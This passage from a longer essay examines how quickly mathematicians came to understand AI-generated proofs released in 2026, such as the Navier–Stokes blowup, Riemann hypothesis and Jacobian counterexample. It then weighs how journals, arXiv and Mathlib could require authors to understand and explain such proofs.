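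People understood the proof about a month before a proof assistant accepted it. Boldt dates a Lean version to late June, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that assumes two older theorems without proving them. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the checking had gone smoothly because the whole argument fits on a few pages. He wrote that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been somewhat longer.

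### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn three complex numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. (There are also versions for any other number of inputs and outputs, as long as the two match.) The conjecture was that if such a rule can be undone near every point, meaning that nearby inputs always give different outputs, then it can be undone everywhere.

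On July 20 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on social media without elaboration. It is a rule that sends three inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the output which input produced it. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the rule. An OpenAI researcher reported the same day that one of his company's models had independently found essentially the same example.

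The counterexample was easy to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the rule in the proof assistant Isabelle on the day of the announcement, and other people verified it in Lean. A patient student could check it by hand. The puzzle was why such a rule should exist. To be reversible near every point, the rule has to make a certain polynomial constant. That polynomial could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, but they all cancel.

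Tao posted an explanation on his blog the next day, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Others had already explained the example in more geometric language, but he wanted a version with less algebraic geometry and fewer apparent miracles.

He starts with the multiplication of polynomials. Suppose someone multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one and shows you only the product, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). You can't tell which of the three factors was the linear polynomial. But if you know the original pair and someone changes it slightly, the roots move only slightly, so you can still tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial, as long as the two polynomials have no root in common. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

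The pairs of polynomials still have to form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao showed by calculation that the pairs satisfying two well-chosen conditions do, but he admitted he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why. His explanation is about as good as explanations of new theorems usually are. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains only which terms occur in Alpöge's formula and calls its coefficients an open problem, although Tao's construction produces the coefficients as well.

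The original post met the text version of the requirement if a write-up only has to let experts check the result. An expert could confirm every step from the formula alone, but nobody could learn from it why the theorem fails. The human-written and waiting versions were met within a day. The person version is harder to judge, because Alpöge may well have been able to explain the example. A commenter on *A Modest Proposal*, Woit's blog post about Navier–Stokes, complained that Alpöge had given no insight into this or several other results he obtained with Claude.

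### How to make a fluid blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move under pressure, friction and outside forces. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the velocity somewhere growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof of September 8 shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), most people who mention the problem mean the case without such a force. The official problem includes both cases, but OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

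The proof built on several years of human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been constructing by hand flows that break down, for simpler equations and with irregular forces. With Fan Zheng, they extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction. They did not use AI. Gamburd quotes Córdoba as answering "I have Luis" when someone asked what he had to set against ChatGPT, OpenAI and Claude.

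In mid-August Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who did use AI, made the force smooth for two related systems of equations. They checked both proofs in Lean. They also had a result about weakened friction but held it back because they had not finished verifying it. On September 1 OpenAI heard a rumor about Alpöge's work and began its own attempt. Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their two proofs on September 7, and OpenAI announced its own the next day, with 166 pages of prose and 616,000 lines of Lean.

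The construction has two parts. The first is a vortex around an axis. In the AI system's own summary, the vortex "spirals inward and gets increasingly elongated". Its speed increases without limit as it shrinks. In one later version of the proof, the speed on the axis rises slightly more than tenfold every time the remaining time falls by a factor of 100. This vortex does not satisfy the equations by itself. It leaves an error in a ring-shaped region around the axis, and this error also grows without limit, so one cannot simply treat it as a smooth outside force.

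The second part gets rid of this error by adding rapid pulses to the flow. Pulses that alternate between +1 and −1 average to zero, but their squares average to 1. The equations multiply the velocity by its own rate of change, so rapid pulses can have a steady effect even though they cancel on average. OpenAI's model chose pulses whose steady effect cancels the growing error. Two families of pulses are enough, but their effects can be added only in positive amounts, so they can push only within a limited range of directions. The vortex therefore has to be designed so that its error lies within that range. The small error that remains is the outside force, which is smooth and fades to nothing at the point where the fluid blows up.

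A specialist would want much more than these two paragraphs, but they contain the strategy, which is roughly what the Leiden Declaration suggests authors describe. In September, very few people could have written them without help from later readers.

### Who read the 166 pages

Institutions reacted before anyone had publicly claimed to have read the whole text. On September 10, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society celebrated the result as "a milestone in the history of mathematics", but said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". It was also concerned that other mathematicians had no access to the model. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said that the problem had "apparently been settled". On September 11, the Fields Medalists issued their declaration against treating solved problems as the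 goal of mathematics. Under the waiting version of the requirement, the Society would have had to postpone its celebration.

Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol published the first responses by outside mathematicians later that month. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the first two papers on the result took it as given and examined what it depends on, without checking the proof. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), the three mathematicians consider flows that are nearly symmetric around an axis, under a force that is analytic in space. The values of an analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere, whereas a smooth function can be zero in one region and nonzero in the next. They prove that flows in a certain class of this kind stay regular, so making one of them blow up would require a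 force that is not analytic in space.

That theorem shows that a seemingly technical difference between two kinds of force can determine whether the fluid breaks down. This helps people understand the assumptions, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI's vortex blows up. Mathematicians can evidently learn something useful about a theorem before they have worked through its proof.

Before the end of September, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, had finished the first part of *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), which they described as "a readable and accessible version" of the proof's sections about the vortex. A companion paper covered the pulses. They credited the mathematics to OpenAI and wrote, "We claim no original mathematical contribution." Their main addition was a simpler model of the flow near the axis, which makes it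 clearer why OpenAI's choices work there. The first part alone runs to more than 170 pages, longer than OpenAI's entire text, so some of the original's difficulty must have come from what it left out.

On November 27, 80 days after the announcement, the same two mathematicians published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026). It gives a self-contained proof rather than just an exposition. Lei and Ren build the vortex in finitely many steps, whereas OpenAI's model added up infinitely many successive corrections. They choose a different flow outside the ring, which lets them drop three stages of the original construction. They also use a single equation to determine all the corrections to the pulses for a given range of scales at once. In the original, these corrections were made in a long cycle, with each round leaving an error for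 the next. Lei and Ren keep two of the original's ideas, one for confining changes in the vortex and one for matching its error with pulses.

This is a good example of what Tao calls digestion. Lei and Ren had to know which parts of OpenAI's argument were essential and which only reflected the route the model happened to take. They also proved a little more than OpenAI had, including that the outside force can be as small as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start.

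Gowers proposed testing whether a new and surprising method will "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Gamburd remarked in September that nobody had yet applied this test to the 166 pages. Lei and Ren give a partial answer. Their rewritten proof keeps the vortex and the pulses, which make sense as a strategy, and drops several of the stranger stages, which turned out to be unnecessary. But it is still well over a hundred pages long and only a week old. Few people are likely to have read it closely, so most mathematicians still depend on a small number of experts for their understanding of the result.

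When it was released, the proof failed the human-written and waiting versions of the requirement. It probably also failed the person version, since its author is OpenAI and not a named person who could answer questions. It was hard to say whether the proof met the text version until somebody tried to read it. Lei and Ren produced their exposition within weeks, so specialists could understand the text, although they evidently thought other readers needed more help. By November 27 all four versions had been met, but it was Lei and Ren's paper, not OpenAI's, that met the person version.

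Lei and Ren report that Alpöge and Buckmaster have also announced a blowup without any outside force, in which the flow repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales.

### Two weeks with the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns zeros that all lie in a vertical strip, and it is the claim that they lie exactly on the center line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that they all stay at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip. A proof of the weaker claim was among the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released on October 6, and it gave mathematicians useful practice for the Riemann hypothesis.

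Thirteen days later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked this proof, "unlike other recent AI proofs". Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who with Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered techniques used in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof did not need new concepts, as mathematicians had long expected any proof would.

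Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, released on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean without a paper, has been much harder to understand. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the following Monday Alpöge admitted he was joking when he said a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. The real length is about 60,000 pages.

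The correction matters for Gamburd's idea of a proof that no one could fathom in a single life. At five pages a day, one reader would need about 33 years instead of 137, which is short enough to fit within a career. Alpöge also wrote that he had deliberately made the Lean version long, and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". If he is right, the length reflects how he and Claude worked more than how deep the theorem is.

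So far people can explain only parts of the proof, as Rubinstein does in his draft guide. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, but he cautions that he is not a mathematician and that software generated his map of the proof automatically. On December 1, eleven days after the release, the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of people in Cambridge, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A lecture that soon is a sign that specialists are making progress, but even a good lecture can leave most of a proof unexplained.

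Buzzard said in late November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes this, along with Alpöge's remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge also said he could not produce anything readable. Taken at face value, Alpöge's remarks suggest that he would have trouble giving the talk that Tao asks of authors, at least about the final part of the argument. The proof therefore met none of the four versions of the requirement on release, and two weeks later it still doesn't clearly meet any.

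In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede conclude that Alpöge's proof is not a proof, because people must be able to share and understand a proof. De Toffoli's earlier account of shareable arguments was less strict, since it did not require that readers trained to follow the argument already exist. By that standard, Alpöge's proof may turn out to have been shareable from the start. One can agree that it has brought little understanding so far without deciding, two weeks after its release, that it is not a proof.

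Understanding might also come from a different proof. Landymore mentions another mathematician who says he has worked on the hypothesis for more than ten years, and who released his own proof early because of Alpöge's announcement. If that proof, which is shorter than 1,000 pages, holds up, people may learn from it why the theorem is true while most of the 17 million lines remain unread. It is unclear whether this would satisfy the waiting version, which requires someone who can explain the proof but doesn't specify which proof when there are two.

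### The four-dimensional sphere

The newest result came yesterday, December 4, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere (a higher-dimensional version of the surface of a ball) continuously, without tearing or gluing, also matches it smoothly, without kinks. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but never smoothly.

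OpenAI released six papers, totaling about 465 pages, and a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers contain further results, including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, OpenAI told readers that the papers were unpolished research material and that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes.

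The papers take two routes to the conjecture. One uses Khovanov homology, a way of attaching algebra to knots, and the other counts solutions to monopole equations from physics. Only the monopole route has a Lean proof. Someone who read the Khovanov homology paper and saw that the release included a checked proof might assume that Lean had confirmed that paper's argument, when it had checked the monopole argument.

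Kim Morrison recognized the Khovanov route immediately, because it follows a program that Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Their "lasagna modules" use knots to study four-dimensional spaces. Morrison was delighted, but joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), the day after the release, that without a Lean proof this route might be "nonsense". Morrison opened a public project to formalize it, with a blueprint in ordinary prose, and invited mathematicians to correct the blueprint and set their AI systems to work on it.

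The blueprint would help people understand the argument as well as check it, but Morrison has barely started it. No independent mathematician had publicly confirmed the papers by December 5, so the waiting version of the requirement has not been met. The text version may have been met, since there is plenty of prose, but readers will need time to find out whether it is intelligible.

### Late or never?

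The table lists the dates. It includes the cycle double cover proof, which Jim Geelen and Sang-il Oum explained, but not the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proof, which experts had worked through within 13 days.

| Result | Released (2026) | Accepted by a proof assistant | First full explanation by people | Wait after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance disproof | May 20 | By June 26 | May 20 | None |
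| Cycle double cover | July 10 | July 10 | By early August | Under a month |
| Jacobian counterexample | July 20 | July 20 | By July 21 | A day at most |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | September 8 | September 8 | November 27 | 80 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | November 21 | None by December 5 | 15 days so far |
| Four-dimensional Poincaré | December 4 | By December 5 | None by December 5 | 1 day so far |

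Gamburd predicted in September that AI systems would "before too long" produce proofs that nobody can read. The opposing view is that explanations of machine proofs will come, but later than the proofs. So far the dates support this view. Every result in the table more than three weeks old has an explanation, and people took less than three months to produce each one. For comparison, the referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture spent several years on it.

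Three of the explained results were short, though. The cycle double cover proof fills three pages, the nine mathematicians needed only a few pages for the unit-distance problem, and the Jacobian counterexample is a single formula. The Navier–Stokes proof was much longer and took much longer to explain. If the wait keeps growing with the length of the proof, the short cases are weak evidence of how soon people would understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

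Page counts may be a poor measure of how hard a proof is. In his comments on the unit-distance problem, Gowers proposed a better one, the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. For the unit-distance disproof, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. Another, which Sawin suggested, is to use number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the whole list would be fairly short. He said he was speculating, but his idea makes the disagreement with Gamburd more precise. If an expert could rebuild a 60,000-page proof from 20 pages of hints, the proof is badly written, and people will eventually rewrite it. A proof would be unreadable in Gamburd's sense if even the shortest list of hints were too long for anyone to absorb. Nobody knows yet whether Alpöge's proof is unreadable in this sense or just badly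 written.

Readers of the explained results also had a head start, because the AI systems had used human ideas that some of these readers had developed or studied for years. Number theorists already knew the towers of number systems in the unit-distance disproof, Córdoba and his colleagues had worked out the strategy behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and Dunn and Radziwiłł recognized their own techniques in the quasi-Riemann proof. Gamburd describes Peter Sarnak's test, in which an AI system would have to prove a deep theorem without access to any human mathematics. Sarnak expects current methods to fail. A system that passed might well use ideas that no living mathematician had been trained to recognize, and the record of 2026 would help little in predicting whether people could follow its proof.

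The strongest reason to be careful with these dates is that all the problems in the table were well known, so explaining a solution to one of them was worth a month of a mathematician's time. Erdős's problem attracted nine prominent mathematicians, whom OpenAI had sought out. Litt observed that his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few specialists that any problem may lack attention. The waits in the table are therefore probably among the shortest, and many less famous machine proofs from the same months remain unread. When nobody has explained one of those proofs, the most likely reason is that nobody has tried. This differs from the difficulty Gamburd describes, but it has the same effect under a rule that makes the community wait for an explanation.

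AI also helped people catch up. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample and confirm several of his calculations, and Rubinstein had AI help with his guide. If AI systems get better at explaining proofs, the wait for human understanding may become shorter even as the proofs get longer. The wait could also grow, because the number of mathematicians who can judge an explanation increases slowly.

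The 2026 results show that the requirement should apply to accepting a proof rather than to releasing one. Requiring an explanation before accepting the Navier–Stokes theorem would have delayed its acceptance by 80 days, and Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol could still have studied its consequences in the meantime. But Lei and Ren, Tao and Rubinstein all began with a proof that somebody else had released without an adequate explanation. Tao explained Alpöge's formula the day after Alpöge posted it in July, which he could not have done if a rule had kept Alpöge from posting it until he could explain it himself.

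## Can journals, archives and proof libraries apply the requirement?

Mathematicians who want to explain machine proofs can choose which ones to explain, as Tao did with the Jacobian counterexample. A journal or archive would have to apply the explanation requirement to every submission, with the volunteers it had. OpenAI showed in October 2026 that a single sender can produce a large amount of material.

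### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for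 frontier research.

Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. A 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, uses two other new results from the release. Anyone who had to take responsibility for that paper would also have to take responsibility for those results.

Fewer than half of the results came with code that a proof assistant can check. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 percent, counting only complete Lean certificates. In November, Xena put it at about 45 percent, counting papers with any Lean code, even if it covered only an intermediate result. OpenAI had also promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, so later additions may explain part of the difference. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

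Even experts such as Avigad and colleagues found most of the write-ups "impenetrable", though they called the mathematics "astonishing and important". They also noticed that many of the papers differ from their Lean code, sometimes significantly. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI committed to better exposition and citations in future releases.

### The cost of asking questions

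Suppose a journal wanted to question somebody about each of the 722 manuscripts and assigned two experts to each one. If each expert spent eight hours reading the manuscript, one hour asking questions and one hour writing a report, the work would take 722 × 2 × 10 = 14,440 hours. If each expert could spare 50 hours a year, the journal would need 289 experts to finish in a year.

Eight hours may be far too little. In AI fails' *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving a proof of an open problem they had posed in 2015. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found the proof in about an hour. It was a little over seven pages long, well written on the surface, and in the researcher's own area. But the researcher couldn't see the intuition behind it or keep all the notation in mind, and decided it would be easier to prove the result from scratch. The new proof was two pages long and gave a slightly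 stronger result, but finding it took so long that the researcher fell behind on other work.

If each expert needed a 40-hour week to read a manuscript, the total would rise to 60,648 hours, and the journal would need more than 1,200 experts. In both calculations, the questioning itself takes only 1,444 hours, and experts spend almost all their time preparing to ask good questions.

A journal could apply the person version of the requirement more easily than an archive, which has no referees. Journal referees already read each paper closely, so an hour of questions would add relatively little to their work. arXiv, where mathematicians and other scientists post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions across all its subjects in September 2026. An hour of questioning per submission, not counting time to read it, would have required about 250 people working full-time that month.

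Somebody also has to prepare the answers. If an OpenAI employee needed a week to learn each manuscript, one person would need nearly 16 years for all of them, at 46 working weeks a year. For an average result, the model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. At $100 an hour, the two experts in the cheaper calculation would cost the journal $2,000 per manuscript, so checking whether anyone understands a proof may now cost more than finding it.

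### What journals and archives ask for now

In June, before the October release, Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported that journals were receiving more AI proofs than their editors could vet. The current rules mostly address this with requests that authors be honest and take the blame for mistakes.

The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires authors in its journals to declare any AI tool they used, whether for ideas, calculations, proofs or language, and to explain how it contributed. Authors "take full responsibility for the content of the work" and must check it for errors and plagiarism. The society doesn't accept AI systems as authors because they can't be accountable.

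The policy doesn't require authors to be able to explain the proof. An editor may ask for more details about the tool and how the authors used it, but those are questions about the software. Someone who submitted a correct machine proof, declared where it came from and accepted responsibility for it could comply without understanding its main idea. A suspicious referee might still object, but only under the journal's ordinary standards.

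arXiv also allows authors to use AI if they disclose it. The Aperiodical quotes its code of conduct, under which each author "takes full responsibility for all its contents, irrespective of how the contents were generated". In May 2026 arXiv attached a penalty to this rule. If moderators find "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a language model wrote, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will.

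A citation of a paper that doesn't exist would presumably count as evidence of this kind. The penalty works well against careless people, because a moderator can spot such a mistake without understanding the mathematics. Someone who checks the references and removes any stray chatbot remarks is unlikely to face the penalty, even if they don't understand any of the proof.

As the number of papers kept growing, arXiv also began to limit how many each person could submit. Since October 1, nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the cap as a "stopgap" while arXiv works out better practices. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) describes a series of earlier restrictions, including a January rule that new authors need an endorsement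 from an established author.

Total submissions still rose with the cap in place. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, about 4 percent more than in September. The number might have risen faster without the cap, but one month is too short a trial to tell.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has made the amount of science entering the record each month depend on how much time its volunteers have. Rejected papers count toward an author's limit, so an author whose paper is wrongly rejected loses one of that month's two submissions. The objection about volunteers' time would apply at least as strongly to the explanation requirement. Many supporters of the requirement would accept a slower pace, since they think mathematics should not move faster than people can understand it. But arXiv's limit is a crude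 way to achieve this, because it is the same for an author who can explain ten good papers and one who can't explain any.

The AI proofs that worried Tao are in the public database of Erdős problems, which Thomas Bloom runs. Some came from people who admitted that they couldn't check them, so in practice submitters did not have to understand a proof before it appeared. This let readers learn of possible solutions sooner than a stricter rule would have, but it left the work of vouching for them to experts who had no obligation to do it.

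### Mathlib's stricter rule

The people who run Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, ask for more than the London Mathematical Society or arXiv. According to Mathlib's contribution guide, contributors who use AI must name the tools, explain how they used them, and be able to "vouch for all the code" and "understand all the content written by an AI". Other people review proposed changes before they are added to the library, and the guide warns contributors who don't meet this standard that they are "expecting others to do the real work".

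Reviewers can test a contributor's understanding by commenting on the code, since the contributor has to address each comment before a maintainer will approve the code. A contributor could paste the comments into a chatbot, but a reviewer who keeps asking for changes may well notice when the answers are inconsistent.

| Institution | Disclose AI use | Take responsibility | Supply a readable text | Be able to explain |
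|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Mathematical Society journals | Yes | Yes | Not in the AI rules | No |
| arXiv | Yes | Yes | Not in the AI rules | No |
| Mathlib | Yes | Yes | Yes, as readable code | Must understand AI-written content |

Programmers have adopted similar rules. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking others to review it, and "should be able to answer questions about their work during review". This is close to the person version of the requirement. LLVM's maintainers can apply it because they already talk with each contributor, whereas editors of mathematics journals usually communicate with authors through anonymous referees and letters months apart.

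Mathlib's rule is narrower than Tao's talk rule in one way, because a person might understand every line of a Lean proof, and how it fits into the library, without being able to give experts a good talk about the theorem. The maintainers need to know that somebody can look after the code, and a formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem shows why they care so much.

### A correct proof that a library didn't want

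In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions is to place their centers on a highly symmetric grid called the E₈ lattice. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, but in March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska started a project to formalize the proof in Lean. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that they wanted a formal proof that people could read, maintain and reuse.

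By February 2026 the project had about 20,000 lines of Lean and a detailed blueprint. Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., then finished the formal proof in five days, using the human-written definitions and blueprint. This brought the project to 80,000 lines, which were later compressed to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues, who include a researcher at Math, Inc., say that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up.

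Lean accepted the proof, but the code was awkward to work with. Gauss wrote some proofs that ran to hundreds of lines. It also wrote proofs that weren't needed, such as one that 4 = 2 + 2 and others for special cases of results already in Mathlib. It introduced many small definitions without the supporting lemmas needed to use them in other proofs, and often repeated a pattern instead of turning it into a lemma. The team was still investigating how closely the code followed the planned argument.

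These habits don't affect whether the theorem is true, but they make a changing library harder to maintain. If the maintainers replace the definition of a lattice with a better one, somebody has to repair every proof that used the old one. An argument that appears in five places may need five repairs. If a 300-line proof breaks in the middle, whoever repairs it has to work out what that part was for, and the person who submitted it may not know.

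The team eventually stopped trying to clean the code. According to Avigad and colleagues, it was better to throw it away and write the formal proof properly, "still with ample help from AI". They expect Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value for the same reason. Kevin Buzzard praised that achievement and continued his own formal proof of a more modern argument.

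The complaint in Mathlib's contribution guide about AI-written code dates from March 2026, and AI systems have become much better at programming since then. They may soon maintain the code as well as write it, and if they learn to write well-organized libraries, maintenance will become a weaker reason to demand understanding. But mathematicians also want to adjust definitions, notice connections and find generalizations as they work with a library. That is hard to do in code that nobody understands, even if an AI system keeps it running.

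Useful proofs that Mathlib doesn't accept could be kept in other collections. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed one called "merely true". Thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* discusses it as a way to reduce the load on Mathlib's reviewers, who already had nearly 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, before the largest AI releases. Another collection, Lean Pool, is a middle option between Mathlib and "merely true". It replaces most human review with automatic style checks and language-model review, and holds 129 projects with about 900,000 lines of code.

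This division seems sensible. Somebody who only needs a checked theorem can find it in a collection that requires little else, while Mathlib's maintainers keep requiring contributors to understand their code. A rejection from Mathlib then doesn't have to imply doubt about whether the theorem is true. Journals could similarly distinguish between listing a checked result and publishing a paper about it.

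### Rehearsed answers and hidden AI use

When people benefit from passing a test of understanding, some will try to pass it without understanding the proof. For example, an author subject to Tao's talk rule can ask an AI system to write the slides, a script and answers to likely questions.

An author who comes to understand the proof while rehearsing has satisfied the requirement. An examiner could interrupt the talk with unexpected questions to distinguish that author from one who has only memorized the script, but would need to know the proof well to judge the answers. On a video call, the speaker might also be reading the answers from a screen.

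Disclosure rules are easier to evade, because a dishonest author only has to say nothing. When the Lean community debated disclosure on Mathlib, the maintainer Bryan Gin-ge Chen said that knowing about AI help changes what feedback would be useful to the author. Niels Voss replied that putting a pull request at a disadvantage just because its author had used AI would create bad incentives, a worry much like Timothy Chow's.

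Even honest people may not know what to disclose. Alex Kontorovich told the Lean community in January 2026 that he used Claude to find theorem names and remind him of syntax, then pasted the relevant parts into his code. He asked whether the result counted as "AI-generated" or was "still 'mine'". Others in the discussion liked to record an AI system as a co-author of each change to the code. The London Mathematical Society's journals do not allow an AI system to be listed as a co-author.

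Editors would learn more from a short account of how a text was written than from a label. Avasthi opens the post about arXiv by admitting that he or she "ranted to Claude", let it organize the complaints into a draft, then argued with it and revised the text. Readers can tell roughly who contributed the opinions and who arranged them. Few authors will be this candid if editors reject work because of such admissions.

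The person version doesn't depend on such admissions, but editors would still want them for other reasons, such as giving credit and knowing which kinds of mistakes to look for.

### Nervous speakers and large teams

Editors could accept written answers to be fair to authors who are nervous or working in a second language, but an AI system could write those answers. Editors could instead offer an interpreter, send the main topics in advance, or let the author take long pauses and write formulas on a board. Each of these takes time or money, which small volunteer-run journals would find hard to provide.

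Journals could save time by questioning only authors who arouse suspicion. But editors may be quicker to suspect an amateur, or somebody from an unfamiliar university, than a famous professor who has started submitting a paper every week. Choosing papers at random would be fairer. If a journal chose one paper in 20, the lower estimate for OpenAI's manuscripts would fall from 14,440 hours to about 720.

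Random checks would also affect people who submit in bulk the most. If each paper had a 5 percent chance of being checked, somebody who submitted 20 would have a 64 percent chance of being questioned at least once. Combined with a penalty like arXiv's one-year ban, this might deter authors from submitting papers they can't explain. It would do little about a single unexplained proof of a famous theorem, but editors would presumably want to question those authors anyway.

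Large collaborations need a different arrangement, because sometimes no member knows the whole proof. In the sphere-packing project, Seewoo Lee could have answered questions about certain inequalities, since the blueprint used Lee's proof of them, and other people had worked on other parts of the argument. Gauss wrote some parts, and it is less clear who could have answered for those while the team was still comparing them with the blueprint.

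Mathlib deals with this by asking people to divide their work into small, self-contained pull requests. Each one has somebody who can vouch for it, so the library can grow far beyond what any one contributor knows. A journal could likewise ask a team to name someone to answer for each part of the proof, and at least one person who can explain how the parts fit together. If nobody can answer for some part, the team should say so in the paper, so that readers can decide whether a checked proof of that part is enough.

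### Companies that don't need a journal

All these rules depend on the author wanting something from the institution. OpenAI published its October manuscripts in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and wrote its own procedures for revisions and citations, so no editor could have stopped publication by asking for an explanation.

arXiv would have been a poor place for the release anyway. At two papers a month, one submitter would need 361 months, or about 30 years, to post all 722. But arXiv applies the cap to whoever submits a paper and not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. By the same method, a company with 361 willing employees could post the whole collection in a month. They would also need enough endorsements, and moderators might well object.

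Companies still want mathematicians' approval, as Gamburd observed. OpenAI says it consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence about how to release the October results. It also published some details of how it obtained them, although Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts. The company said it was still looking into alternatives to GitHub that the mathematical community would host. That gives the community a chance to set conditions, though OpenAI can return to its own site if it finds them too demanding.

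A more promising approach may be to have companies pay for explanations. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding major results that AI produces. Using this money to pay mathematicians to work through the October proofs could achieve more than a rule that the company is free to ignore. But the company would probably choose which results counted as major, and mathematicians who depended on its money might be reluctant to conclude that a proof was uninteresting. An independent group could reduce both problems by choosing the proofs and distributing the money.

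### Recorded talks, registries and automatic screening

Tao lists several new projects that could help institutions deal with the growing number of proofs. One is *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed journal that publishes videos of research talks. Because the talk is the publication, authors have to show more of their understanding than is required under the London Mathematical Society's AI rules.

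A recording is a weaker test than a live talk, though. The speaker can read from a script, record the difficult part repeatedly and cut out the hesitations, and nobody can interrupt. Reviewers could send the speaker a few questions and ask for a second, unedited recording of the answers. This would help somewhat, but the speaker would still have time to consult an AI system. The journal is probably most valuable for rewarding people who explain mathematics, whether or not they found the proof themselves.

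Registries of formal proofs, such as Palomar, another project on Tao's list, can help with a different task, checking that large proofs compile. This can take more computing power than most mathematicians have. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A well-funded registry could compile each proof once for everybody and record the exact statement, the axioms and the checking programs that accepted the proof.

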